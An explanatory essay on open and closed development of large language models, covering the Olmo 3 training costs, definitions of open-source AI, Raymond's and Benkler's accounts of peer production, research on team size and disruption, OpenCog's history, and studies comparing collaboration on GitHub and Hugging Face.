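# Open and closed development of advanced AI, and whether open collaboration suits research

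## What can be open in AI development

Open development of artificial intelligence (AI) means building AI systems in public, so that outsiders can watch, criticise and contribute to the work while it is under way. Closed development takes place inside one organisation, whatever it releases afterwards. Most well-known AI products are developed this way, as are many of the models that companies describe as open.

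Open collaboration has a strong record in software. Programmers across many companies and countries built the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, by publishing their code and accepting changes from strangers. The debate about AI depends on three questions: whether this kind of collaboration also suits new, specialised research, what experiments and past projects show about open and secret work, and what changed when companies began to let anyone download large trained models. Answering any of them requires knowing what can be shared, which depends on how developers make a model.

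### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts as the model works through vast amounts of text, until its predictions are good.

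*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of how a developer built its models. It covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory. The team first assembled a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources, then chose how much to draw from each. They used the resulting mix of 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions, and the other on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs.

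Post-training, which shapes a model's skills and behaviour, came next. The team trained the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of responses that score well more likely.

All this takes a great deal of computing power. The larger Think model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days from the start of training to the final tests on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2.75 million. Pretraining and the two short stages after it took about 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, partly because there is little theory to guide the choice of settings and the team had to run several versions of each stage.

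The $2.75 million covers only the final run, which used a training recipe that Ettinger and colleagues had already worked out on models with 7 billion weights or fewer. A training recipe is the set of choices (data, architecture, settings, schedule) that produces a model. Finding one also costs money, some of it spent on experiments that fail. Anyone who gets the recipe can skip much of this work.

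### What a developer can share

Ideas are the easiest part of AI development to share. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) reports that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. James Landay, who directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nearly every major advance in model architecture came out of published research that other laboratories could examine in detail. Readers of a paper still have to implement its ideas themselves, and published code saves them that work. Separate programs clean the data, train the model, test it and run it, so a developer can publish one kind of code and keep the rest private.

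Developers decide separately whether to release their training data. The Olmo team published both its full pool of data and the exact mix it trained on, so another group can repeat the training or try a different selection. Access to the data also lets researchers catch errors they would otherwise miss. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of test questions that end up in the training text. A model may then improve during reinforcement learning even when the scores it receives are meaningless, and a researcher who cannot see the data may credit the wrong cause.

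Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a model privately or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data. A developer who publishes the weights shares the product of the expensive training run, but not how to reproduce it. Checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training, reveal more about how the model was made. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of a 16-billion-weight model trained on AMD chips. The release includes checkpoints from every major stage, along with the settings, data mixtures, training code and test procedures.

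Developers can also publish logs and failed experiments, though this is less common. A log records a training run as it happens, including crashes, and publishing a failed experiment can save others from repeating it. Finished papers leave most of this out.

The right to contribute is a separate form of openness, since a person may be able to read all of a project's code and still have no say in what the project tries next. A developer can also be open or secretive about its plans. Bostrom counted goals, capabilities and safety techniques among the things a laboratory might disclose. He also imagined openness well beyond current practice, with always-on webcams and microphones that would let outsiders listen to research conversations and management meetings or even join in. He concluded that openness is "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", which means a laboratory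 can be very open in one respect and completely closed in another. He expected the consequences to differ between dimensions, especially for races between developers.

Bostrom's list does not include model weights. In 2016 the argument was mainly about algorithms, source code and scientific ideas. It did not yet cover the possibility that a company might spend a great deal of money training a general-purpose model and then let anyone download it.

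### Open release and open development

Openness in AI can apply to what a developer releases (open release) or to who can see and join the work before release (open development). The computer scientist Percy Liang used the phrase "open development" in the title of a conference talk about a project he helped start at Stanford (Liang 2026, in *Marin*). Four cases show how much the two kinds of openness can differ.

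| Model or project | What the developer releases | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Use of the model, without its weights | Inside the company |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Weights, a technical report and some infrastructure code | Inside the company |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and training logs | Within a team from the institute and several universities |
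| Marin (begun at Stanford) | Weights, checkpoints, data recipe and code | In public view, with an invitation to outsiders to contribute |

Claude is mostly closed. Anthropic publishes some of its research, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) explains that users can only send the model queries and read its replies, and that its detailed workings and training are proprietary.

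Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page where the Chinese company distributes its model, describes K3 as "open-weight". Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes its data and training code. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly ninety times as many as the larger Olmo 3 models, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes. Most people will use a model this large through a company that hosts it, and Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through one marketplace. When Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed its training datasets and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot released the weights later that month with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.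 Outsiders received the finished model and a description of it but had no part in developing it.

Olmo 3 is a fully open model: its developer published the weights, training data, code and recipe, so outsiders can trace how it was built. But these records came out with the finished models, so critics of the data choices had little chance to object before the team had used its computing budget. Marin tries to give outsiders that chance by sharing its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe the aim as extending the word "open" from the model to the entire scientific process behind it. In September, Open Athena announced the project's largest run so far in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run had a public tracker and a published forecast of how well the model would perform.

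A laboratory could also do the reverse, using Bostrom's webcams to let the world watch every meeting while keeping its weights private. A company can open some of its models and not others. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google both offer families of open-weight models but provide their most capable systems only through services they control.

### What counts as "open source AI"

In software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The public gets the source code, the text that programmers read and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. AI has no obvious equivalent of source code, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October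 2024.

The Initiative requires four freedoms, which let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Weights released without the code and data information don't meet these requirements, even if a company labels them "open source weights".

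The data information requirement is a compromise, and it drew the most argument. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. They must say where to get data that is merely viewable in public, or that is available from a third party, perhaps for a fee. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patients' records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative's reasoning is partly that laws that permit training on data often limit passing it on. It believes that requiring developers to share all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

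Critics reply that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce a model, and that transparency and security suffer as well. The disagreement depends largely on what outsiders want to do. People who want to modify a finished model can usually train the existing weights further without the original data. Finding out why the model behaves as it does is harder without that data, and the Initiative itself accepts that training data is important for study. Landay's examples of such questions are how the data shapes a model's cultural assumptions and how fairly it represents different populations. For research, the stricter view is therefore stronger, though it would shut out fields such as medicine, where much of the data can never be public.

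Some definitions are stricter than the Initiative's, and others are looser. Stanford HAI has adopted the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which it describes as covering code, tools and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. Stanford HAI also wants outsiders to have a real way to contribute. *Make intelligence open and accessible to all*, from the American company Reflection AI, promises weights, research papers and software, but not training data. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient across data, code, weights and documentation, and sets no single correct level for every system.

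Everyday usage of "open source" is even looser. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* called K3 open source before Moonshot had released the weights. Willison credits Moonshot itself with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

Most models that people call open fall short of the Initiative's definition because their releases are incomplete. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that many such releases exclude the training data or the full code, so the word "open" often overstates how much an outsider can see. Licences are the other obstacle. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This requirement is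 hard to reconcile with the freedom to use the system without asking permission.

Volunteers tested the Initiative's definition on real models. Pythia, T5, an early OLMo and two models from the LLM360 project passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, acceptable terms or both. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise, not a certification, and the models are now old. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this does not mean they meet its definition for AI.

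The Initiative's test covers the finished system and the terms on which people get it, so a team could pass and still have worked in private until the day of release. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, thinks licences were never central to open source. In a December 2026 talk, written up in *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (Tamari, 2026), he attributed open source's success to an "architecture of participation", in which anyone can add or replace a part without breaking the whole. He added that nobody yet knows what the "unit of sharing" is for AI.

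## How open collaboration builds software, and why research may differ

A small repair shows how open collaboration works in software. Suppose a user of an open-source mail program finds that it crashes on any message with an empty subject line. She can look for the fault in the source code herself or post a report explaining how to reproduce the crash. She or another programmer then writes a change and sends it to the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version. A maintainer reads the change, opens a message with an empty subject line, and runs the project's other tests to check that nothing else has broken. If all is well, the maintainer merges the change, or adds it to the official version. The next release brings the repair to every user, some of whom will find other faults and report or fix them in the same way.

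Few people in this cycle need to understand the whole program. The user only needs to notice a crash, and the maintainer can tell within minutes whether it has been fixed.

The programmer Eric Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, gave the best-known account of why this works. He had believed that a few experts needed to design operating systems and other very complex programs centrally and release nothing until it was ready, which he called the cathedral style. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, released early and often and delegated whatever he could, and several thousand part-time programmers around the world produced a stable operating system. Raymond called this the bazaar style and tested it on his own mail program, fetchmail. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado (2004), his group of testers grew to about 300 people, and one user sent in a critical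 design decision. Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough users on different machines, somebody will run into each fault and somebody will find its cause obvious.

### The conditions Raymond and Benkler named

Under the heading *Necessary Preconditions for the Bazaar Style*, Raymond wrote that people working in this style can test, debug and improve a program but would find it very hard to originate one. Neither he nor Torvalds had tried, and fetchmail grew out of an existing program called popclient. The first outside developers need something they can run, however crude and badly documented. They also need what Raymond called a "plausible promise", a reason to believe the program will become worth their time.

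In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler treated open-source software as one case of "peer production", in which many people make something together without owning it or taking orders from a firm. He argued that motivation is rarely the obstacle, because a project that can reach enough people needs only a little from each. In his account, the limits are modularity (how far the work divides into parts that people can do separately and then join), granularity (how small those parts are), and how much effort it takes to integrate them. The total amount of work is not one of the limits, so people can build even an enormous program this way if it divides into parts that one person can finish in a spare evening.

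EdTech Books' study guide to the article, *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, adds that tasks should come in several sizes to suit people with different amounts of motivation, and that a low-effort process for integrating contributions must include quality control to protect the project from bad ones.

### When it pays to check what strangers send

A simple calculation shows how much depends on quality control. Suppose a project receives N proposals from outsiders. A share p of them are good, each good one is worth V to the project, and checking any proposal costs C. The project has to check them all to find the good ones, so its net gain is

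N × (pV − C).

The project gains from openness when pV is greater than C. The number of proposals affects only the size of the gain or loss. The table compares two invented cases with 100 proposals each.

| | Bug fix | Untested idea for a new model architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are good (p) | 30% | 1% |
| Value of a good one (V) | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of checking one (C) | $50 | $5,000 |
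| Expected value of one proposal (pV) | $300 | $2,000 |
| Net result for 100 proposals | gain of $25,000 | loss of $300,000 |

In this example, a good architecture idea is worth 200 times as much as a good bug fix, but inviting architecture ideas loses money because they cost more to check. A team can check a bug fix by running a program for a few minutes. To check an architecture idea, it has to train a model with the new architecture and compare it with one trained the old way. The $5,000 estimate for that check assumes that a small model is enough. If the team could judge the idea only by repeating the final run of the larger Olmo 3 Think model, the check would cost about $2.75 million.

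The project could avoid the loss in several ways. It could accept proposals only from people with a good record, which would be profitable if more than 2.5% of their ideas were good. It could ask contributors to run the experiment themselves and send the evidence, although someone would still have to verify it. Or it could screen ideas with a cheaper test first. Suppose a $100 trial on a tiny model passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Screening all 100 proposals costs $10,000, and running the full check on the 11 or so that pass costs roughly $53,500 in total. The project can expect to find 0.8 good ideas, worth $160,000, so it gains about $96,500 instead of losing $300,000. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, depend on similarly cheap checks.

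The formula assumes that a check always gives the right answer. In research it often doesn't. An idea may work in a tiny model but fail at full size, and a new design may do badly at first because people have spent years tuning the settings for the old one. The formula also leaves out who does the checking and who benefits. A company that checks an idea can keep the benefit, but in an open project a few maintainers do the work and everyone shares the benefit.

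### Why new research may not fit

New, specialised research can fail to meet Raymond's and Benkler's conditions in several ways. People who want to fix Linux can already run it, but someone with a new theory of how machines could learn may at first have only an argument that it should work. With nothing to run, there are no users to report faults, and it may be unclear what would count as a fault.

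Qualified people may also be scarce. Raymond's principle relies on somebody finding the problem obvious. If only fifty people understand a field well enough to help, inviting a million others will mostly add proposals that don't work, which raises N in the formula but lowers p. The few who can help may also depend on tacit knowledge, which is know-how they haven't written down and may not be able to write down. A researcher who has trained many models may sense that a run is going wrong before being able to explain why. Code and papers leave out much of this knowledge, and newcomers usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

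The parts of a new design may also need to be consistent with one another. A mail program's handling of subject lines has little to do with its handling of passwords, so two strangers can work on them separately. In an unfinished theory, each part may depend on choices that nobody has yet made about the others. Unless one person or a small group keeps the whole design in mind, contributions that look sensible individually may not fit together. Success may also be hard to recognise for years, which makes C very large and leaves reviewers to argue from taste.

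These objections apply most strongly early in a project. Once a group has a working model and a test that most people accept, an outsider can change one part and measure the result. Much AI research consists of such changes to existing systems, so a large part of the field is outside the scope of these objections.

The usual reply is that science has long been open and collaborative. Researchers publish their methods, strangers criticise and extend them, and specialised fields still advance. James Landay has observed that nearly every major advance in model architecture came out of published research, which supports this view. Openness may even help most where nobody knows which approach will work, since many people can try different ones. Benkler later put more weight on this point, stressing in *Peer Production and Cooperation* that experimentation and tacit knowledge are important under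 uncertainty. According to his page history, Raymond added a passage in 1999 on how useful bazaars are for exploring possible designs.

But most published science has relied on final disclosure, in which a laboratory typically works on an idea in private for months or years and shares the results only when the work is complete. That record is good evidence for publishing, but much weaker evidence for letting strangers take part while an idea is still half-formed, because scientists have seldom worked that way.

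### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

Studies of citations offer some indirect evidence. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The 2019 *Nature* version covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one, which citation counts alone cannot do.

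Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score ranges from 1, when all of these later papers cite the paper and none of its references, to −1, when they all cite it alongside its references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

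Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results. Some of the difference in disruption arises because large and small teams take on different kinds of project. But nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

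The software data don't show that an open project with hundreds of contributors is a poor place for new ideas. Wu and colleagues counted only a project's core members, those who made more changes than its average contributor, so a program with three main developers and hundreds of occasional helpers counts as the work of a small team. Bazaar projects can have this structure. The evidence also has a gap for AI research. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computing, where researchers often publish at conferences and the database covered only journals.

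Other researchers have also disputed the main finding. Over the decades covered by the data, reference lists grew longer and many more papers were published, and both changes affect the index. Petersen and colleagues (2024) corrected for these changes in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. Teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread).

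Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, then tested how far the answer depended on each analyst's choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine, and kept the 60 they considered equally plausible. In 58 of these, larger teams were less disruptive by a statistically significant margin. But even the largest estimated effect was below 2% of a standard deviation per extra team member. On their average estimate, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, whereas the gap between a highly disruptive author and a typical one is 30% of a standard deviation.

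The argument resumed in October 2026, when Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, traced the small-team advantage to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, and a longer list lowers the score even if the work is just as original. Suppose the paper in the example above had reported the same discovery but cited several more papers. Three of the six later papers that seemed to cite only the new work might also cite one of the added references, and ten other papers might cite the added references without citing the new work. The score would then be (3 − 5)/20, or −0.1.

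Huang and Xie deleted references at random until papers by teams of every size had lists of similar length, and the pattern reversed. They also devised a measure that scores a paper against each reference separately and averages the results. Across about 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was much better at identifying prize-winning work. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors causes disruption, since large teams may also have better equipment or choose different topics.

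Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu is also the first author of the original study. The three objected that the new measure gives obscure references too much weight. If 100 papers cite a discovery and only 40 have cited one of its references, the score against that reference cannot fall below 0.2, even if all 40 also cite the discovery. A long list of little-known references therefore raises the average. Their example is the 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter at extremely low temperatures, from sodium atoms. It won a Nobel Prize for extending a result that another group had just obtained with rubidium. The original index scores it at −0.55 and the new one at +0.61. Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to produce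 strongly developmental work.

Part of this dispute is about how a good measure should score breakthroughs. Huang and Xie expect recognised breakthroughs to score highly, while Lin, Yang and Wu think many breakthroughs develop earlier work and should score low. The sodium paper is a persuasive example for Lin, Yang and Wu's view. Even so, the small effects that Leibel and Bornmann found are a weak basis for deciding how to organise research. Readers also can't tell from the number of authors on a paper whether outsiders could see or join the work, because a team of three can work in public and a company can put hundreds of people on a secret project.

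### Do ideas need people in the same room?

Distance is more directly relevant to open collaboration, because contributors to an open project often live far apart. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) analysed about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counted a team as on-site if all its members worked in the same city. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero was 28% for on-site teams and 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap came from other differences between the teams. After controls including field, period, team size and the individual authors, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%.

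These results use the original disruption index and do not control for the length of the reference list, so Huang and Xie's criticism may apply to them too. A second part of the study avoids this problem by using authors' own statements of who did what. Lin, Frey and Wu collected 89,575 of these statements from four journals and, for 21,373 scientists, compared on-site and remote papers by the same person. These scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when on-site and 51% when remote. Their share in performing experiments hardly changed, from 42% on-site to 43% remote.

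Junior researchers seemed to lose the most from working remotely. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation records had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, but this fell to 23% when one had far more citations. On-site teams showed no such drop. Lin, Frey and Wu's explanation is that early ideas rely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, so people benefit from being together, whereas later work is easier to write down and divide. The sociologist Erin Leahey similarly suggested to Axios that data analysis may suit remote work because a team can split it into small, separate tasks (*Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas*, 2023). This is close to Benkler's condition of modularity.

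It is uncertain whether distance causes the penalty. A group may instead spread across cities because the remaining work is technical. Part of the penalty may also be specific to an earlier period. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) followed groups with the same authors before and after they split between institutions. After splitting, a group was on average about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research, against a typical probability of roughly 10%. In the 2010s the penalty faded and then became an advantage. Chen and colleagues connect the change with better video calls, shared documents and broadband, and they found that splitting mattered less in countries with better broadband.

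The evidence on who conceives research is the most useful part of this work for judging open projects, because it describes what people did and doesn't depend on the disputed index. It suggests that a few people in close contact may be better able to form an idea, and that a wider group can do more once the idea is clear enough to write down. Raymond's advice to start with something that runs is consistent with this. But the remote teams in these studies were made up of chosen colleagues, so the results don't show how well strangers would do.

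### OpenCog, an open attempt at general AI

OpenCog tested the idea directly. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt, Webmind, which aimed in the late 1990s to run many pattern-recognising programs across the internet, but the technology of the time could not support it. Goertzel's next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, was more tightly structured and belonged to his company Novamente. OpenCog started from that engine's code in January 2008, so it had an existing base, as Raymond advised.

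The release was a framework for AI research built around the AtomSpace, a database that stores pieces of knowledge and the links between them. The developers planned separate systems around it for reasoning, learning, language and deciding what to pay attention to. The design that was supposed to turn these parts into a mind was mainly Goertzel's.

OpenCog's early development relied heavily on paid staff. *The Open Cognition Project* lists the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, as a founding sponsor that paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer. Novamente contributed personnel. Google funded 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project in the summer of 2008.

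The students' work fits Benkler's conditions well. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the most successful students found "summer sized chunks" that were useful in themselves and part of the larger plan. Filip Maric replaced the core of an existing program that analyses English grammar. The new version found the best analysis of a sentence faster than the old one, which anyone could check by running both. Another student moved much of the project's probabilistic reasoning system from private code into the open version. A third built a visual interface for biologists who disliked typing commands. None of these tasks required deciding whether the overall design would produce a mind.

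Money remained a problem. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), Goertzel was still trying to recruit programmers and said that most funding so far had come from applications built for particular industries. Novamente and the Hong Kong government jointly funded one project to put an OpenCog character into a game world made of blocks. The hope was to earn money for research and eventually let millions of players teach the system.

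By May 2024, OpenCog listed the AtomSpace, its networking and storage tools and the grammar software as active, stable and supported, but listed the reasoning system that the student had helped to move in 2008 as abandoned or obsolete, along with the attention system and the robot software. Developers had used OpenCog in robotics, finance, genomics and chatbots, but the commercial projects did not cover the costs, and OpenCog acknowledged having "far more ideas and possibilities than there is time or money". Goertzel and colleagues had meanwhile redesigned the system almost from scratch as Hyperon, so that it would be easier to use and could run at a larger scale.

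OpenCog therefore produced usable software but did not reach its main goal. The parts that lasted are mostly ones a programmer can test alone, such as a database or a grammar tool. The unsolved part was making everything work together as a general intelligence, where a volunteer had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped. The checking-cost argument would predict this pattern.

OpenCog is only one project, and openness may not have been what limited it. Webmind and the Novamente engine grew out of the same ideas but did not start as open projects, and they did not produce general intelligence either. OpenCog's design may have been wrong, or it may have needed far more money and computing power than it had. Goertzel and colleagues still argued in 2023 that systems built around large language models would not reach human-level general intelligence, while companies with huge computing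 budgets were getting their best results from those systems. A success would have been just as hard to interpret. Linux shows that open collaboration can build an operating system, but not how often similar attempts fail, or what Torvalds could have done with a paid staff working in private. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would need to compare groups working on the same problem with similar resources, some sharing their work as they go and others keeping it private.

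## How work on open models differs from work on open software

OpenCog's volunteers worked on ordinary program code, which they could read, change and test piece by piece. Most open AI projects today publish a file of weights instead, and the sites that host these files record who changes them. Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, where each project has a repository, an online folder with a history of saved changes, called commits. Hugging Face hosts model repositories on the same underlying system.

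In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) compared about 1.43 million GitHub repositories with 1.44 million model repositories on Hugging Face, then interviewed ten practitioners who had worked on both open software and open models. They concluded that people who build open models collaborate much less than people who build open software, and that model builders collaborate mostly with colleagues.

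### How much people contribute, and who they are

The table shows averages per repository. Issues and discussions are the two sites' message threads, and users star or like projects that interest them.

| Per repository | GitHub (software) | Hugging Face (models) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, mean | 1,464 | 10.7 |
| Commits, median | 24 | 2 |
| Issues or discussions, mean | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Issues or discussions, median | 0 | 0 |
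| Stars or likes, mean | 142.8 | 0.9 |
| Stars or likes, median | 16 | 0 |

Software repositories have about 137 times as many commits as model repositories by the mean, but 12 times as many by the median. A few very busy projects raise the mean, especially on GitHub, where one repository had nearly 72 million commits. That repository adds about 50 commits to the average for all 1.43 million repositories there. The median is a better guide to a typical project, so the hundredfold gap that Ye and Zhou emphasise is a misleading description of everyday practice.

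Their sampling may also have widened the gap. They took nearly every model repository they could find, but sampled the software repositories from a pool of 437 million, grouped by star count. The median software repository in their sample had 16 stars, while a simple random sample would probably have had a median of zero, since GitHub is full of exercises and abandoned experiments. But popularity doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories in each sample, the totals work out to about 2,360 commits per software project and 21 per model. People who committed to the popular software projects shared a project with 422 others on average, compared with seven for the models.

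The contributors differ too. For models published by organisations, 79.55% of the people who made commits belonged to the publishing organisation, 19.36% worked for Hugging Face, and 1.09% came from elsewhere. Ye and Zhou contrast this with an earlier study of company-owned software, in which outsiders made 56.7% of commits. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first are shares of contributors and the second is a share of commits.

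*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) allows a closer comparison, as it covers PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers, three widely used software toolkits for AI. Among developers with at least five commits, outsiders made up 39%, 52% and 68% respectively, yet a single company made 80% of the commits in each project. Outsiders may do less of the work in major AI software than the 56.7% figure suggests, but they are far more common there than in model repositories.

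In Hugging Face discussions about models, 91% of participants came from outside the publishing organisation. The largest groups of threads there were questions about how to use a model (40.0%) and reports of how well it performed (22.3%), whereas on GitHub 42.7% of threads were bug reports and 28.2% were suggestions. One Hugging Face user reported that a Llama model did better with a plain prompt than with its official chat format. A report like this helps other users, but it doesn't include a fix that the developer could merge.

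### Model code on GitHub

People develop models only partly on Hugging Face, although these comparisons treat it as the place where development happens. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) traced 904 language models to the 325 GitHub repositories that held their training code. The GitHub repositories had about 140,000 commits and the matching Hugging Face ones had 17,000, so counting only the Hugging Face commits would miss nearly nine tenths of the total.

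The kind of work also differed. Changes to a model's architecture or code made up 29.7% of commits on GitHub and 14.4% on Hugging Face. Changes to the training system made up 9.0% and 0.8%. User documentation was the largest category on Hugging Face, at 38.8%. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees described GitHub as a workshop and Hugging Face as a registry for finished models.

This weakens the comparison of discussion topics as well as the commit counts. Someone who finds a bug in a model's training code has good reason to report it on GitHub, where it would count as a discussion of software. But Ajibode and colleagues studied popular models with public training code, and such models are unusual. Only about 8% of the 388,444 models in their initial search had a matching GitHub link on their page. Many of the others may have had no public development. Even when a model has many GitHub commits,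 outsiders may not have made them.

Hugging Face also differs from GitHub in its history and customs. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot note in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* that Hugging Face added discussions and pull requests (proposals to change someone else's repository) only in May 2022. Ye and Zhou's software sample goes back to 2016. People who adapt a model often publish the result in a new repository, which Hugging Face lists in the original's "model tree". Each of these repositories has perhaps two commits, which lowers the average.

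The commit counts therefore overstate the difference in how much people collaborate. The evidence that outsiders rarely change an organisation's published weights is stronger, because many organisations keep those weights on Hugging Face.

### Why weights are hard to edit together

Ye and Zhou showed their interviewees the results before asking what might explain them, so their agreement only weakly confirms the findings. The interviewees' accounts of the obstacles are more useful.

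The first obstacle is that people can't compare weights line by line. A maintainer who receives the repair for the crash on empty subject lines can see which lines of code changed and why. Further training may change most of a model's weights by small amounts, so comparing the old and new files could show billions of different numbers, none of which means much alone. One interviewee asked how people could work together if nobody could trace their changes. Another described attempts to split weight files into chunks and track which ones change. This would save storage, but a reviewer still couldn't tell what a change does. Testing the new model helps, but it shows only how the model behaves on the questions in the test.

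A project cannot assign each part of a model to a separate group. A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, and training adjusts all the layers to suit one another. If one group retrained the fifth layer while another retrained the tenth, each would be fitting its layer to a version of the model that no longer existed once they combined their work. Weights therefore lack the modularity that Benkler thought peer production needed.

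Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly. They usually start from random numbers and take the data in a random order, and differences in hardware or software can alter the result. Suppose a contributor reports that a change raised a test score from 70 to 70.5, but repeat runs without the change score anywhere from 69.5 to 70.5. A reviewer would need several runs of each version to tell whether the change helped. One interviewee called it nearly impossible to replicate a training state perfectly. Collaboration only requires that an improvement show up reliably across runs, though checking this is still expensive.

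Each training run requires expensive computing. An interviewee whose company had invested more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing, said that individual contributors couldn't afford to take part. That sum covers a whole company's work, though, and people can test many ideas on small models for far less. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why outsiders don't train the largest models than for why they don't propose changes to them.

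When companies withhold data, outsiders also can't suggest better sources. Companies may withhold it to comply with privacy rules or to protect an advantage over competitors. One interviewee said that even companies that ask the public to help gather data keep the later stages internal.

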